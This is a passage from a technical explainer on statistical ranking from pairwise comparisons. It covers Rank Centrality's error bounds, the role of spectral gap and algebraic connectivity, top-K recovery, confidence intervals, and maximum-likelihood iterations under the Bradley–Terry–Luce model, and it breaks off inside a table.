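To prove this, Negahban and colleagues construct about $e^{n/128}$ different sets of nearly equal scores. The sets are so similar that $kd$ comparisons per item are not enough to reliably identify which one produced the results, but they differ enough that picking the wrong one causes an error of the stated order.

The factor $(b-1)/(b+1)$ is the largest relative error you can make by ignoring the data and giving every item the same score. If $b = 2$, that error is at most one third. If $b = 1$, all items have the same score and the guess is perfect, so the lower bound has to be zero.

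For a fixed $b$ greater than 1, the bounds in both theorems contain $1/\sqrt{kd}$, but the upper bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* later removed this factor with a sharper analysis. Rank Centrality therefore has the best possible rate for random pairs, up to a constant.

### Any connected graph

Real schedules are seldom random. Fang and colleagues note that real comparison networks often have clusters and very unequal numbers of opponents, which the random model fails to capture. Theorem 1 covers any connected graph in which each pair joined by an edge meets $k$ times. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest numbers of opponents, and let $\kappa = d_{\max}/d_{\min}$. Then

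$$\frac{\|\pi - \tilde\pi\|}{\|\tilde\pi\|} \le \frac{C\, b^{5/2} \kappa}{\xi} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{k\, d_{\max}}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 4n^{-C/8}$, provided that $k\,d_{\max} \ge 4C^2 b^5 \kappa^2 (\log n)/\xi^2$. The bound gets worse when some items have many more opponents than others, which makes $\kappa$ large, and when $\xi$, the spectral gap, is small.

The spectral gap measures how well connected the graph is. Its definition uses a simpler random walk that ignores the results: at each step, the token moves to one of the current item's opponents, all equally likely. The matrix of this walk has eigenvalues $1 = \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n \ge -1$, and the gap is

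$$\xi = 1 - \max(\lambda_2, -\lambda_n).$$

When the gap is near 1, the starting point stops affecting the walk almost immediately, but when the gap is 0.0005, some effect remains for about 2,000 steps. The table gives the gap for several schedules, and its last column gives the value computed from $\lambda_2$ alone.

| Comparison graph | Pairs | $\xi$ | $1 - \lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 100 items | 4,950 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
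| 100 items with ten random opponents each | 500 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Two groups of 50, all pairs within each, one pair between them | 2,451 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Ring of 101 items | 101 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
| Ring of 100 items | 100 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Star: one item meets the other 99 | 99 | 0 | 1 |

Theorem 1 requires a sample size that grows as $1/\xi^2$. A ring of 101 items would therefore need about four million times as many comparisons per item as a schedule that compares every pair.

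The gap is zero for a ring of 100 but not for a ring of 101, even though the two schedules are almost the same. This is because a ring with an even number of items has two sides, and every comparison is between one side and the other. The simple walk changes sides at every step, so the side it is on always depends on where it started, and $\lambda_n$ is exactly $-1$. A star also has two sides, with the central item on one and all the others on the other. For any two-sided graph, the bound in Theorem 1 is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

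Rank Centrality nevertheless works on a star. Each outer item's score divided by the central item's score equals the observed odds that the outer item beats the central one. An item that won 20 of its 30 games against the centre gets twice the centre's score.

The trouble comes from substituting the simple walk, which has no self-loops, for Rank Centrality's own walk. With perfect data, Rank Centrality's self-loops keep all of its eigenvalues nonnegative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the proof also works with $1 - \lambda_2$ in place of $\xi$. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) lists a finite version of the bound for the star, which fits the definition using $1 - \lambda_2$.

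### The proof

Perfect data would produce a matrix $\tilde P$ whose stationary distribution $\tilde\pi$ is the true scores. Real data produce $P = \tilde P + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is noise. The proof bounds the noise, then shows that the ideal walk converges to $\tilde\pi$ quickly enough to keep the noise from accumulating.

After $k$ games, the win fraction of a pair typically misses the true probability by at most about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. The matrix divides this error by $d_{\max}$. Errors from different pairs are independent, so they partly cancel. An item's self-loop, for example, contains the errors from up to $d_{\max}$ opponents, but their sum is typically only about $\sqrt{d_{\max}}$ times as large as one of them. That leaves an error of about $1/(2\sqrt{k\,d_{\max}})$. To measure the whole matrix, Negahban and colleagues use its operator norm $\|\Delta\|_2$, the largest factor by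 which it can stretch a vector. They prove that

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{k\,d_{\max}}}$$

with the probability stated in Theorem 1. The $\log n$ allows for the unluckiest of the $n$ items.

The effect of the ideal walk's starting point fades at a rate that depends on the walk's second-largest eigenvalue. For the three chess players this eigenvalue is about 0.38, so in the long run each step leaves about 38 per cent of the remaining distance to the true scores. P's share, for example, was 0.082 too low after one step and 0.030 too low after two.

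The eigenvalue depends on the true scores, which nobody knows in advance. Negahban and colleagues therefore compare the ideal walk with the simple walk on the same graph. The scores differ by at most a factor of $b$, which limits how different the two walks can be in their flows between items and in the time they spend at each item. It follows that the ideal walk's gap is at least

$$\frac{\xi}{b^2 \kappa}.$$

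This is a cautious estimate. For the chess players, $b = 4$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\xi = 1/2$, so the guaranteed gap is 1/32, or about 0.03. The actual gap is 0.62.

The last part of the proof follows the distance between the observed walk and the true scores. Each step shrinks the existing distance by some factor $\rho < 1$, while the noise adds a little new error. Errors from earlier steps have shrunk more often, so the total is at most the new error times $1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots$, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. In the limit, this gives

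$$\frac{\|\pi - \tilde\pi\|}{\|\tilde\pi\|} \le \frac{\sqrt{b}\,\|\Delta\|_2}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \lambda_{\max}(\tilde P) + \sqrt{b}\,\|\Delta\|_2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\tilde P)$ is the ideal walk's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The sample-size condition in Theorem 1 keeps $\sqrt{b}\,\|\Delta\|_2$ below half of the guaranteed gap, so $1-\rho$ is at least the other half. Inserting the two bounds gives Theorem 1, with $b^{5/2}$ as the product of $b^2$ from the comparison of walks and $\sqrt{b}$ from the formula above. The published proof drops a factor of 2 along the way, which changes the constant but not the rate.

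Theorem 2 then needs only a fact about random graphs. If $d \ge 10C^2 \log n$, it is very likely that every item has between $d/2$ and $3d/2$ opponents and that the spectral gap is at least 1/2.

The proof relies on detailed balance, which means that the flow from any item to another equals the flow back. A walk with this property is called reversible. Weighting the items by their true scores turns a reversible matrix into a symmetric one, whose eigenvalues limit how much a single step can stretch any vector. Without this symmetry, the distance could grow before shrinking, even if all the eigenvalues except the first were small. The comparison with the simple walk also uses reversibility, because it expresses both gaps in terms of flows between pairs. Only the ideal matrix has to be reversible, not the observed one.

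### Choosing which pairs to compare

Theorem 1 implies that an organiser who can choose the pairs should aim for a large spectral gap and give all items similar numbers of opponents. More pairs do not necessarily help. In the table, giving each item ten random opponents takes 500 pairs and produces a gap of about 0.4. The two groups of 50 use almost five times as many pairs but have a gap of 0.0008, because only one of those pairs compares items from different groups.

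Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked which graph gives the most accurate estimates from a fixed number $N$ of comparisons. They studied maximum likelihood and measured the squared error of the log-scores, summed over all $n$ items. In the worst case, this total grows as $n^2/N$ when every pair is compared, and no graph has a better rate. A star achieves the same rate, and so does an expander, a graph in which each item has few opponents but the spectral gap is large. For a ring, a line or two groups joined by one pair, the total grows at least as fast as $n^3/N$. With 100 items, this is about 100 times larger, ignoring constants.

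When comparisons are scarce, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander with few opponents per item, since comparing every pair even once takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Their result for the star also applies to Rank Centrality, because both methods reproduce the observed odds there. The star is therefore among the best schedules, up to a constant factor, even though Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for it. Its practical drawback is that the central item has to take part in every comparison.

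Error bounds based on electrical resistance are more precise than those based on the spectral gap. Hendrickx and colleagues treat each edge of the graph as a resistor of one ohm. The resistance between two items is low if many short routes connect them, and high if the only route is long. Their method fits scores to the logarithms of the observed odds by least squares. When $k$ is large, its error is at most of order $b\sqrt{\Omega_{\max}/k}$, where $\Omega_{\max}$ is the largest resistance between any two items. They also prove that every method has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{\Omega_{\text{avg}}/k}$, where $\Omega_{\text{avg}}$ is the average resistance. A follow-up, *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), determined the best possible rate for large $k$ up to a constant factor.

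On a line of $n$ items, where each meets only its neighbours, the resistance between the two ends is $n - 1$, so the error grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The bound from Theorem 1 grows as $n^2$, even with $1-\lambda_2$ as the gap. Rank Centrality and the least-squares method give identical scores on a line, so the theorem greatly overstates Rank Centrality's error there. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) combines resistance with a spectral gap to bound the errors of maximum likelihood on irregular graphs.

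### From rates to sample sizes

Suppose you want to rank 100 items with a dynamic range of 2, and you take $C = 8$, the smallest value allowed. Theorem 2 then requires

$$kd \ge 128 \times 64 \times 32 \times \log 100 \approx 1.2 \text{ million}$$

comparisons per item. For all that work, it guarantees a relative error of at most 0.71. Giving every item the same score, with no data at all, has an error of at most 0.33. The guarantee becomes better than this guess only after about 5.4 million comparisons per item.

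The theorem's other condition can't be met here, because it requires $d$ to be at least 2,947 and each item has only 99 possible opponents. With $C = 8$, the condition rules out any set of fewer than about 5,500 items. Theorem 1's requirements are weaker if every pair of the 100 items is compared. It then requires about 38,500 comparisons per item, or 389 per pair, and guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

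In practice, far fewer comparisons are enough than Theorem 2 requires. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items with a dynamic range of 10, comparing each item with about 60 others, 32 times per pair. That is about 1,900 comparisons per item, while the theorem would require 4.9 billion. The error was almost indistinguishable from the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the accuracy of unbiased methods. By a rough calculation, the bound is about 5 per cent here.

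The formula in Theorem 2 would give an error of about 1,100 for this simulation, although no set of scores for 400 items can have a relative error above about 20. Theorem 3's lower bound is about 0.00002. The true error lies between these two numbers, but they are so far apart that almost any error would lie between them.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from allowing for the worst case at each step of the proof. The factor $b^{5/2}$ is 316 when $b = 10$. It is probably an artifact of the proof, because in further simulations Rank Centrality stayed close to the Cramér–Rao bound for dynamic ranges up to 100,000. Negahban and colleagues also don't seem to have optimized the constants. Their proof of Theorem 2 requires 288 where the theorem has 128, and gives a bound with 6 where the theorem has 8.

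For planning, a rule of thumb is more useful. If an item plays $m$ games against equally strong opponents of known strength, the standard error of its estimated log-score is about $2/\sqrt{m}$. In a well-connected graph, uncertainty about the opponents adds little, so the relative error of the scores is roughly

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{kd}}.$$

By this rule, an error of 10 per cent takes about 400 comparisons per item, and 5 per cent takes about 1,600. A wide dynamic range raises these numbers somewhat, because lopsided comparisons provide less information.

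The rule does not apply to poorly connected schedules. Suppose 101 equally strong items have 400 comparisons each. If every item is compared equally often with every other, the estimated log-ratio between any two scores has a standard error of about 0.14, so a typical error makes one item look about 15 per cent stronger than the other. If the items are arranged in a ring and each is compared only with its two neighbours, the standard error for two items on opposite sides is about 0.71, so a typical error makes one look about twice as strong as the other.

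## When can the estimated order be trusted?

The relative error in these bounds combines the errors of all the items, so it can be small even when the wrong item comes first. Suppose the best of 100 items has a score of 1.2 and the other 99 each have a score of 1. If a method estimates one of the 99 at 1.3 and every other score correctly, it ranks the wrong item first with a relative error of only about 3 per cent. With 10,000 items, the same mistake would produce a relative error of only 0.3 per cent.

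In the simulation with 400 items, the relative error was roughly 5 per cent. An error of that size could occur even if 399 scores were estimated exactly and one was wrong by as much as a typical item's entire score.

To trust a ranking, we need a bound on the entrywise error, which is the largest error in any single score. Relative to the largest true score, it is

$$\frac{\max_i |\pi_i - \tilde\pi_i|}{\max_i \tilde\pi_i}.$$

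In the example with 100 items, this is 0.3/1.2, or 25 per cent.

### Finding the top K

Often only the best $K$ items matter, such as the finalists in a competition. If we number the items from strongest to weakest, the difficulty depends on the gap between the last item that belongs in the top $K$ and the first that doesn't:

$$\Delta_K = \frac{w_K - w_{K+1}}{w_1}.$$

If the entrywise error is less than $\Delta_K/2$, the top $K$ is correct. Every estimate is then off by less than half the gap, so no item outside the true top $K$ can overtake one inside it. For the chess players with scores of 4, 2 and 1, $\Delta_1$ is 1/2, so P is certain to come first if every estimate is off by less than a quarter of P's true score. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because larger errors in the same direction can leave the order unchanged.

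*Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* proves such a bound for pairs chosen at random. If each item has about $d$ opponents and meets each of them $k$ times, and the dynamic range is fixed, the entrywise error is very likely to be at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n/(kd)}$. Rank Centrality therefore finds the exact top $K$ when

$$kd \ge c\,\frac{\log n}{\Delta_K^2}$$

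for some constant $c$, provided that $d$ is also at least a large enough multiple of $\log n$. Halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons. A lower bound by Chen and Suh from 2015 shows that no method can improve on this rate. The same rate holds for regularised maximum likelihood, although Chen, Gao and Zhang, in *Partial recovery for top-k ranking*, found that the best constant differs between maximum likelihood and the spectral method.

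The factor $\log n$, which disappeared from the bound on the total error, is unavoidable here because the largest of many random errors is bigger than a typical one. With 10,000 items, the largest error is about four times as big as a typical one.

The theorem doesn't give the value of $c$, but we can roughly estimate the lead needed in one of the paper's simulations. It has 200 items, ten with a score of 1 and the rest with a score of $1 - \Delta$. Each pair has a one in four chance of being selected, and each selected pair is compared 20 times, so each item has about 995 comparisons. By the rule of thumb from the last section, the standard error of a log-score is about 0.063. The lowest estimate among the ten strong items is typically 1.5 standard errors too low, and the highest among the other 190 is typically 2.7 too high. To rank all ten strong items above the rest about half the time,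 the method therefore needs them to have a lead of about 4.3 standard errors, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 0.24.

If the items ranked $K$ and $K+1$ have equal scores, $\Delta_K$ is zero, and which one belongs in the top $K$ cannot be determined from any amount of data. A wide dynamic range $b$ also weakens the guarantee, because the error bound grows in proportion to $b$ and the required number of comparisons grows as $b^2$. Whether Rank Centrality needs that many comparisons is an open question.

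### Leaving one item out

Chen and Suh's method, *Spectral MLE*, ran Rank Centrality first and then re-estimated the items' scores one at a time by maximum likelihood. The second stage made it possible to prove an entrywise bound. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that the techniques behind the best bounds on total error don't carry over well to single items. It proved that Rank Centrality alone was enough, but its proof required each item to have at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ opponents, which is about 300 for 10,000 items, ignoring constants. The later theorem reduced the requirement to the order of $\log n$, which is about 9.

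The new proof starts from the fact that one more step of the walk leaves $\pi$ unchanged. The error of an item $m$ therefore splits into three parts:

$$\pi_m - \tilde\pi_m = \sum_j \tilde\pi_j (P_{jm} - \tilde P_{jm}) + (\pi_m - \tilde\pi_m) P_{mm} + \sum_{j \neq m} (\pi_j - \tilde\pi_j) P_{jm}.$$

The first part is the luck in item $m$'s own results, a sum of many independent errors that partly cancel. The second is a fraction of the error on the left, so we can move it to that side. The third is the error in $m$'s score that comes from errors in its opponents' scores, and this part causes the difficulty.

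The opponents' errors would also largely cancel if they were independent of $m$'s results, but the same games affect both. For example, if Q beats P more often than expected by luck, Q's estimated score rises, and the algorithm then uses Q's score to calculate P's.

To break this link, the proof uses a second, hypothetical set of data, in which every transition probability that involves $m$ is replaced with its average value and the rest stay the same. The scores from this data don't depend on the random results of $m$'s comparisons, so their errors do cancel in the third sum. They are also close to the real scores, because only one item's results have changed. Repeating this "leave-one-out" argument for each item bounds all $n$ errors. The hypothetical scores are used only in the proof, so nobody has to compute them.

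### Uneven schedules

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, prove an entrywise bound for any fixed, connected schedule. Let $k_{ij}$ be the number of times that $i$ and $j$ meet. The bound depends on the schedule $\mathcal{D}$ through a single number,

$$\lambda_{\mathcal{D}} = \min_x \sum_{i<j} k_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i x_i = 0 \text{ and } \sum_i x_i^2 = 1.$$

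Mathematicians call $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ the algebraic connectivity. If it is large, no group of items is nearly cut off from the others. Any group of $s$ items, up to half of the total, has at least $s\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}/2$ comparisons with items outside the group.

The table gives $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ for five schedules of 100 items. Each has 4,950 comparisons in total, spread equally over its pairs.

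| Schedule | Comparisons per pair | $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ | $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Star | 50 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Ten random opponents each | 9.9 | about 40 | about 0.16 |
| Ring | 49.5 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Two groups of 50 joined by one pair | 2.02 | 0.08 | 3.6 |

When $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ is at least a constant times $b^2 \log n$, every estimated log-score is very likely to be within

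$$C\,b\,\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}}}$$

of the true one, after both sets of log-scores have been shifted to average zero. The theorem covers both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality. Its version of Rank Centrality moves the token in proportion to the number of losses instead of the fraction, which makes no difference when all pairs that meet do so equally often. The star, for which the 2012 theorem gave no guarantee, does well here.

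The proof for maximum likelihood starts with the items whose error, estimated score minus true score, is above the median. Each time the threshold is raised from there by a step of order $b\sqrt{\log n/\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}}$, at least three quarters of the items still above it are removed. With 100 items, at most 50 start above the median, then at most 12 remain, then 3, then none. The number of steps grows with $\log n$, so the bound is worse than the best one for random pairs by a factor of $\log n$.

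Yang and Ma tested the role of $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ with votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. They drew two schedules for the same 30 models, each with 1,650 comparisons, 110 per model. Both schedules began with ten random opponents per model. The first then repeated pairs within groups of three, while the second added new random pairings of all 30 models. The median $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ was about 8 for the first schedule and 95 for the second. With both ranking methods, the second schedule gave scores closer to reference scores from a separate set of votes.

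Still, $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ is a blunt measure. At the end of the last section, arranging 101 items in a ring made the standard error for two opposite items five times as large as comparing all pairs did. Going by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}}$, it should have been 23 times as large. The bound by Han and colleagues, which covers only maximum likelihood, is finer because it gives each pair its own error. For items $i$ and $j$, the error in the difference between their log-scores is at most of order

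$$\sqrt{R_{ij} \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the resistance between them, as in the last section but with one resistor for each comparison instead of each pair. The dynamic range is fixed here.

In one example, two central items are each compared equally often with all the others, which are never compared with each other. With 100 items in total, the first term is one-seventh as large for the two central items as for two of the others. The second term can hide this advantage when there are few comparisons per pair.

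### Extra comparisons

Adding a comparison between $i$ and $j$ adds $(x_i - x_j)^2$ to the sum that defines $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$. A square is never negative, so the minimum can't fall and Yang and Ma's bound can't get worse.

Adding comparisons can reduce the spectral gap. Suppose 100 items have ten random opponents each, and the organiser then splits them into two groups of 50 and adds every missing pair within each group. The number of pairs rises from 500 to about 2,700, but the spectral gap falls from about 0.4 to 0.19 because the simple random walk stays longer in one group before crossing to the other. With one comparison per pair, $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ rises from about 4 to 10. The extra comparisons weaken the older guarantee even though they contain useful information.

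*Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (May 2026) dealt with this problem by changing the algorithm. In its model, every pair has at least some base probability of being chosen for comparison, and an adversary can raise the probability for any pair. The adversary can represent an unintentional imbalance, such as the excess of comparisons among old items when a researcher adds new ones halfway through a study.

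The paper proves that ordinary Rank Centrality keeps its usual error rate if the spectral gap stays above a fixed level. For smaller gaps, it proposes giving less weight to over-represented pairs. This weighting restores the usual rate if the base probability gives each item at least about $\sqrt{n}$ opponents. In simulations with 30 to 135 items in three very unevenly connected groups, the weighting reduced the error, especially with more items. It made little difference when the pairs were chosen uniformly at random.

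Yang and Ma show that the weights aren't necessary for a good guarantee, up to a factor of $\log n$. They also allow a stronger adversary, who sees the first round of results, and perhaps even the true scores, before choosing which further pairs to compare and how often. If the first round was already well enough connected, the same error bound holds with the $\lambda_{\mathcal{D}}$ of the final schedule. This is consistent with the May simulations, because a guarantee against serious harm doesn't make equal weights the best choice.

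The theorem is useful in practice because organisers often look at early results before scheduling more games. It requires that the adversary can't invent or delete results, that the new games follow the BTL model, and that the adversary fixes the number of extra games before seeing any of their results. It therefore doesn't cover an organiser who keeps ordering rematches until a favourite is ahead.

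### Confidence intervals

To judge whether a particular lead is real, an organiser needs the distribution of the errors, because error bounds with unknown constants are not enough. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, prove that the error of each log-score is approximately normal when $n$ is large and the pairs are chosen at random. The result holds even if each chosen pair meets only once, as long as the average number of opponents grows faster than $(\log n)^{3/2}$.

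Write $v_{ij} = p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. This is largest, at 1/4, for an even match. The standard error of item $i$'s log-score is approximately

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k \sum_j v_{ij}}} \;\text{ for maximum likelihood}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i + w_j)^2 v_{ij}}}{\sqrt{k}\, \sum_j (w_i + w_j) v_{ij}} \;\text{ for Rank Centrality}.$$

The sums run over the opponents of $i$, and in practice the estimated scores replace the true ones. The second standard error is never smaller than the first. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. (The published interval multiplies by $1/s_i$ where it should multiply by $s_i$, as the article's own limit theorem shows.)

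In simulations with log-scores between 0 and 2 and one comparison per pair, the normal approximation fitted very well with 500 or more items. With 500 items, each had about 240 opponents.

Han and colleagues prove a similar result, again for maximum likelihood, for the difference between two log-scores on a fixed, uneven schedule. The result requires the pair to be chosen in advance. If the top two items are chosen after seeing the results, they probably ranked that high partly by luck, so the usual interval would be too optimistic.

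A rank depends on everyone's score, so a confidence interval for it has to allow for errors in all of them. Gao and colleagues give the item of interest its ordinary 95 per cent interval. Every other item gets a wider one, extending slightly more than $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard errors each way, so that all of these intervals are very likely to be correct at once. If $n_1$ intervals lie entirely above that of the chosen item and $n_2$ lie entirely below it, its rank is between

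$$n_1 + 1 \quad \text{and} \quad n - n_2$$

with a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

The resulting intervals can be wide. Suppose each pair of 100 items is compared four times, which takes 19,800 comparisons, and the estimated log-scores are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The strongest item should beat the weakest 88 per cent of the time. By this method, with maximum likelihood scores, the item estimated to be 50th could have a true rank anywhere from about 24th to 76th. The item estimated to be first could have a true rank as low as 28th, or as low as 14th with four times as many comparisons.

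Gao and colleagues build their rank intervals from maximum likelihood scores. *Spectral ranking inferences based on general multiway comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers inference for spectral rankings and also allows comparisons among more than two items. According to Yang and Ma, that paper's error theorem requires far more than $\sqrt{n \log n}$ opponents per item when pairs are sampled unevenly.

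### Letting candidates share a rank

When the intervals overlap this much, giving every candidate a separate rank suggests more certainty than the data support. Michael Pearce and Elena Erosheva's *Bayesian Rank-Clustering* (2025) lets candidates share a rank. It starts with a prior that allows some candidates to have exactly equal scores, then uses the data to update the probability of each possible grouping.

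A simplified calculation with two candidates estimates how likely they are to have equal scores. In the election with twenty voters, C beat B by 11–9. The probability of this count is 0.160 if their scores are equal, and 1/21, or 0.048, if their scores differ and every win probability is equally likely beforehand. If equal and different scores are considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that B and C have equal scores is therefore 0.160/(0.160 + 0.048), or 77 per cent. For B and A, with a count of 16–4, the same calculation gives 9 per cent.

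It gives 72 per cent for C and A, with 12–8. Taken pair by pair, B seems tied with C, and C with A, but B doesn't seem tied with A. This is impossible for exact ties, so rank-clustering compares whole groupings instead of separate pairs. Three candidates can be grouped in five ways, from all tied to all different, but ten can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so a computer has to sample them.

A shared rank means only that the votes don't separate the candidates well enough, given the prior. If 2,000 voters had split 1,100 to 900 in favour of C over B, the same proportions as 11–9, the probability of a tie would be about 0.2 per cent.

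## Does maximum likelihood do better?

Under the BTL model, maximum likelihood gives more precise scores than Rank Centrality unless all the items are equally strong. The difference is often too small to notice, but it can be large for weak items that face much stronger opponents. The two methods are closely related, since repeating a version of Rank Centrality with adjusted weights leads to the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

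### Actual wins and expected wins

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability of the observed results under those scores. As before, $n_{ij}$ is the number of games that $j$ won against $i$, and $k_{ij}$ is the number of games between them. If $W_i$ is item $i$'s total number of wins, the BTL formula gives the log-likelihood

$$\ell(w) = \sum_i W_i \log w_i - \sum_{i<j} k_{ij} \log(w_i + w_j).$$

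At the maximum, a small change in any score makes no difference to first order. Setting the derivative with respect to $\log w_i$ to zero gives

$$W_i = \sum_j k_{ij}\, \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

The right-hand side is $i$'s expected number of wins against its opponents. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the scores for which every item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

In the election with twenty voters, B had 25 pairwise wins, C had 23 and A had 12. The MLE is 0.441 for B, 0.383 for C and 0.176 for A. With these scores, B is expected to beat A on 14.3 ballots and C on 10.7, a total of 25. B actually beat A on 16 and C on 9, so the totals match but the separate results don't.

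### Why the order can follow total wins

When every pair has met $k$ times, the MLE ranks the items by total wins, just as the Borda count does. To prove this, add $k/2$ to both sides of the equation for item $i$. This is what $i$ would expect from $k$ games against an equal copy of itself, so the sum on the right can now include $j = i$:

$$W_i + \frac{k}{2} = k \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

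The right-hand side is now the same function of $w_i$ for every item, and it increases with $w_i$. An item with more wins therefore has a higher score, and items with equal wins have equal scores.

Rank Centrality doesn't always follow this order. Suppose there are three players, X, Y and Z, and each pair plays twenty games a season for two seasons. In both seasons X wins 24 games, Y wins 25 and Z wins 11.

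| Season | X–Y | X–Z | Y–Z | MLE for X, Y, Z | Rank Centrality for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14–6 | 10–10 | 19–1 | 0.405, 0.435, 0.159 | 0.444, 0.389, 0.167 |
| Second | 10–10 | 14–6 | 15–5 | 0.405, 0.435, 0.159 | 0.409, 0.432, 0.159 |

The MLE is the same in both seasons because the log-likelihood depends on the results only through the win totals. Rank Centrality puts X first in the first season and Y first in the second. It weights wins, but not losses, by the opponent's score, so in the first season X gained a lot from the 14 wins over Y, while the ten losses to Z lowered X's score no more than losses to Y would have.

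If the BTL model holds, the win totals contain all the information in the results about the scores. The two seasons then differ only by chance, but that difference changes Rank Centrality's estimates and makes them less precise.

With an incomplete schedule, the MLE no longer has to follow total wins, because the items' expected wins depend on whom they played.

### When there is no finite solution

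An unbeaten item has no finite MLE because, for any finite score, its expected wins are fewer than its games. The same happens to a group of items if none of them has lost to an item outside the group.

Ford's condition rules this out by requiring every group of items to have at least one win against the items outside it. If one group's scores grow without limit relative to the rest, at least one observed upset has a probability that approaches zero, so the likelihood also approaches zero. The maximum must therefore lie at finite scores. It is also unique, because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the log-scores and has a single peak once their average is fixed.

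When data fail the condition, Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, suggests giving each player one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary player with a score of 1. Someone who won all three games against opponents who also have a score of 1 then has four wins and one loss, and a score of 4 instead of infinity. In Bayesian terms, this assumes beforehand that a player's chance of beating the average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The correction also connects groups that never met, since everyone has played the imaginary player.

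### Solving the equations

The likelihood equations usually have no closed-form solution, so a computer has to approach it step by step. Zermelo's method of 1929 divides both sides by the sum that multiplies $w_i$, then uses the result as an update:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j k_{ij}/(w_i + w_j)}.$$

Newman starts from the same equation but first moves the terms for games that $i$ won to the left:

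$$\sum_j n_{ji}\, \frac{w_j}{w_i + w_j} = w_i \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{w_i + w_j}.$$

Dividing by the sum on the right gives another update:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j n_{ji}\, w_j/(w_i + w_j)}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(w_i + w_j)}.$$

Suppose one player has won 20 of 30 games against another, so the ratio of their scores should be 2. If both scores start at 1 and are updated in turn, Newman's method reaches a ratio of 2 at the first update. Zermelo's method gives ratios of 1.71, 1.93 and 1.98 after one, two and three rounds.

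Newman counted how many rounds each method needed before every player's estimated chance of beating the average player was within a millionth of its final value. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 |
| Dominance among captive wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 |
| Plays in American football | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 |
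| Poll on political figures | 67 | 76,632 | 54 | 8 |
| Photographs judged by age | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 |

*Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the method to comparisons among more than two items and reports that it needs roughly 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than Zermelo's.

If the computer updates both players at once in the 20–10 example, Newman's formula changes the ratio from 1 to 4, then back to 1, and so on forever. In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) found more generally that simultaneous updates can fail to converge, and that updating one item at a time is the more important reason for the method's speed. Newman had already proved that one-at-a-time updates reach the MLE from any starting point if a finite MLE exists.

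### The likelihood equations as a random walk

Newman's rearranged equation also describes a random walk. Suppose a token moves from $i$ to $j$ at the rate

$$q_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{w_i + w_j}.$$

If the token spends a share $w_i$ of its time at each item $i$ in the long run, the left side of the equation is the flow into $i$ and the right side is the flow out. The MLE is therefore the stationary distribution of a walk, as Rank Centrality's scores are. But this walk's rates depend on the scores we want to find.

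In *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) solve this by guessing the scores, using the guess to fix the rates, and computing the stationary distribution. If the guess is that all scores are equal, every denominator is the same and the rates are proportional to the win counts. They call this first round Luce Spectral Ranking. The stationary distribution gives the scores used to set the rates in the next round, and repeating this process converges to the MLE.

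If all pairs that have played each other met the same number of times, the first round gives exactly the same scores as Rank Centrality. The rounds for the first season of X, Y and Z are as follows.

| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
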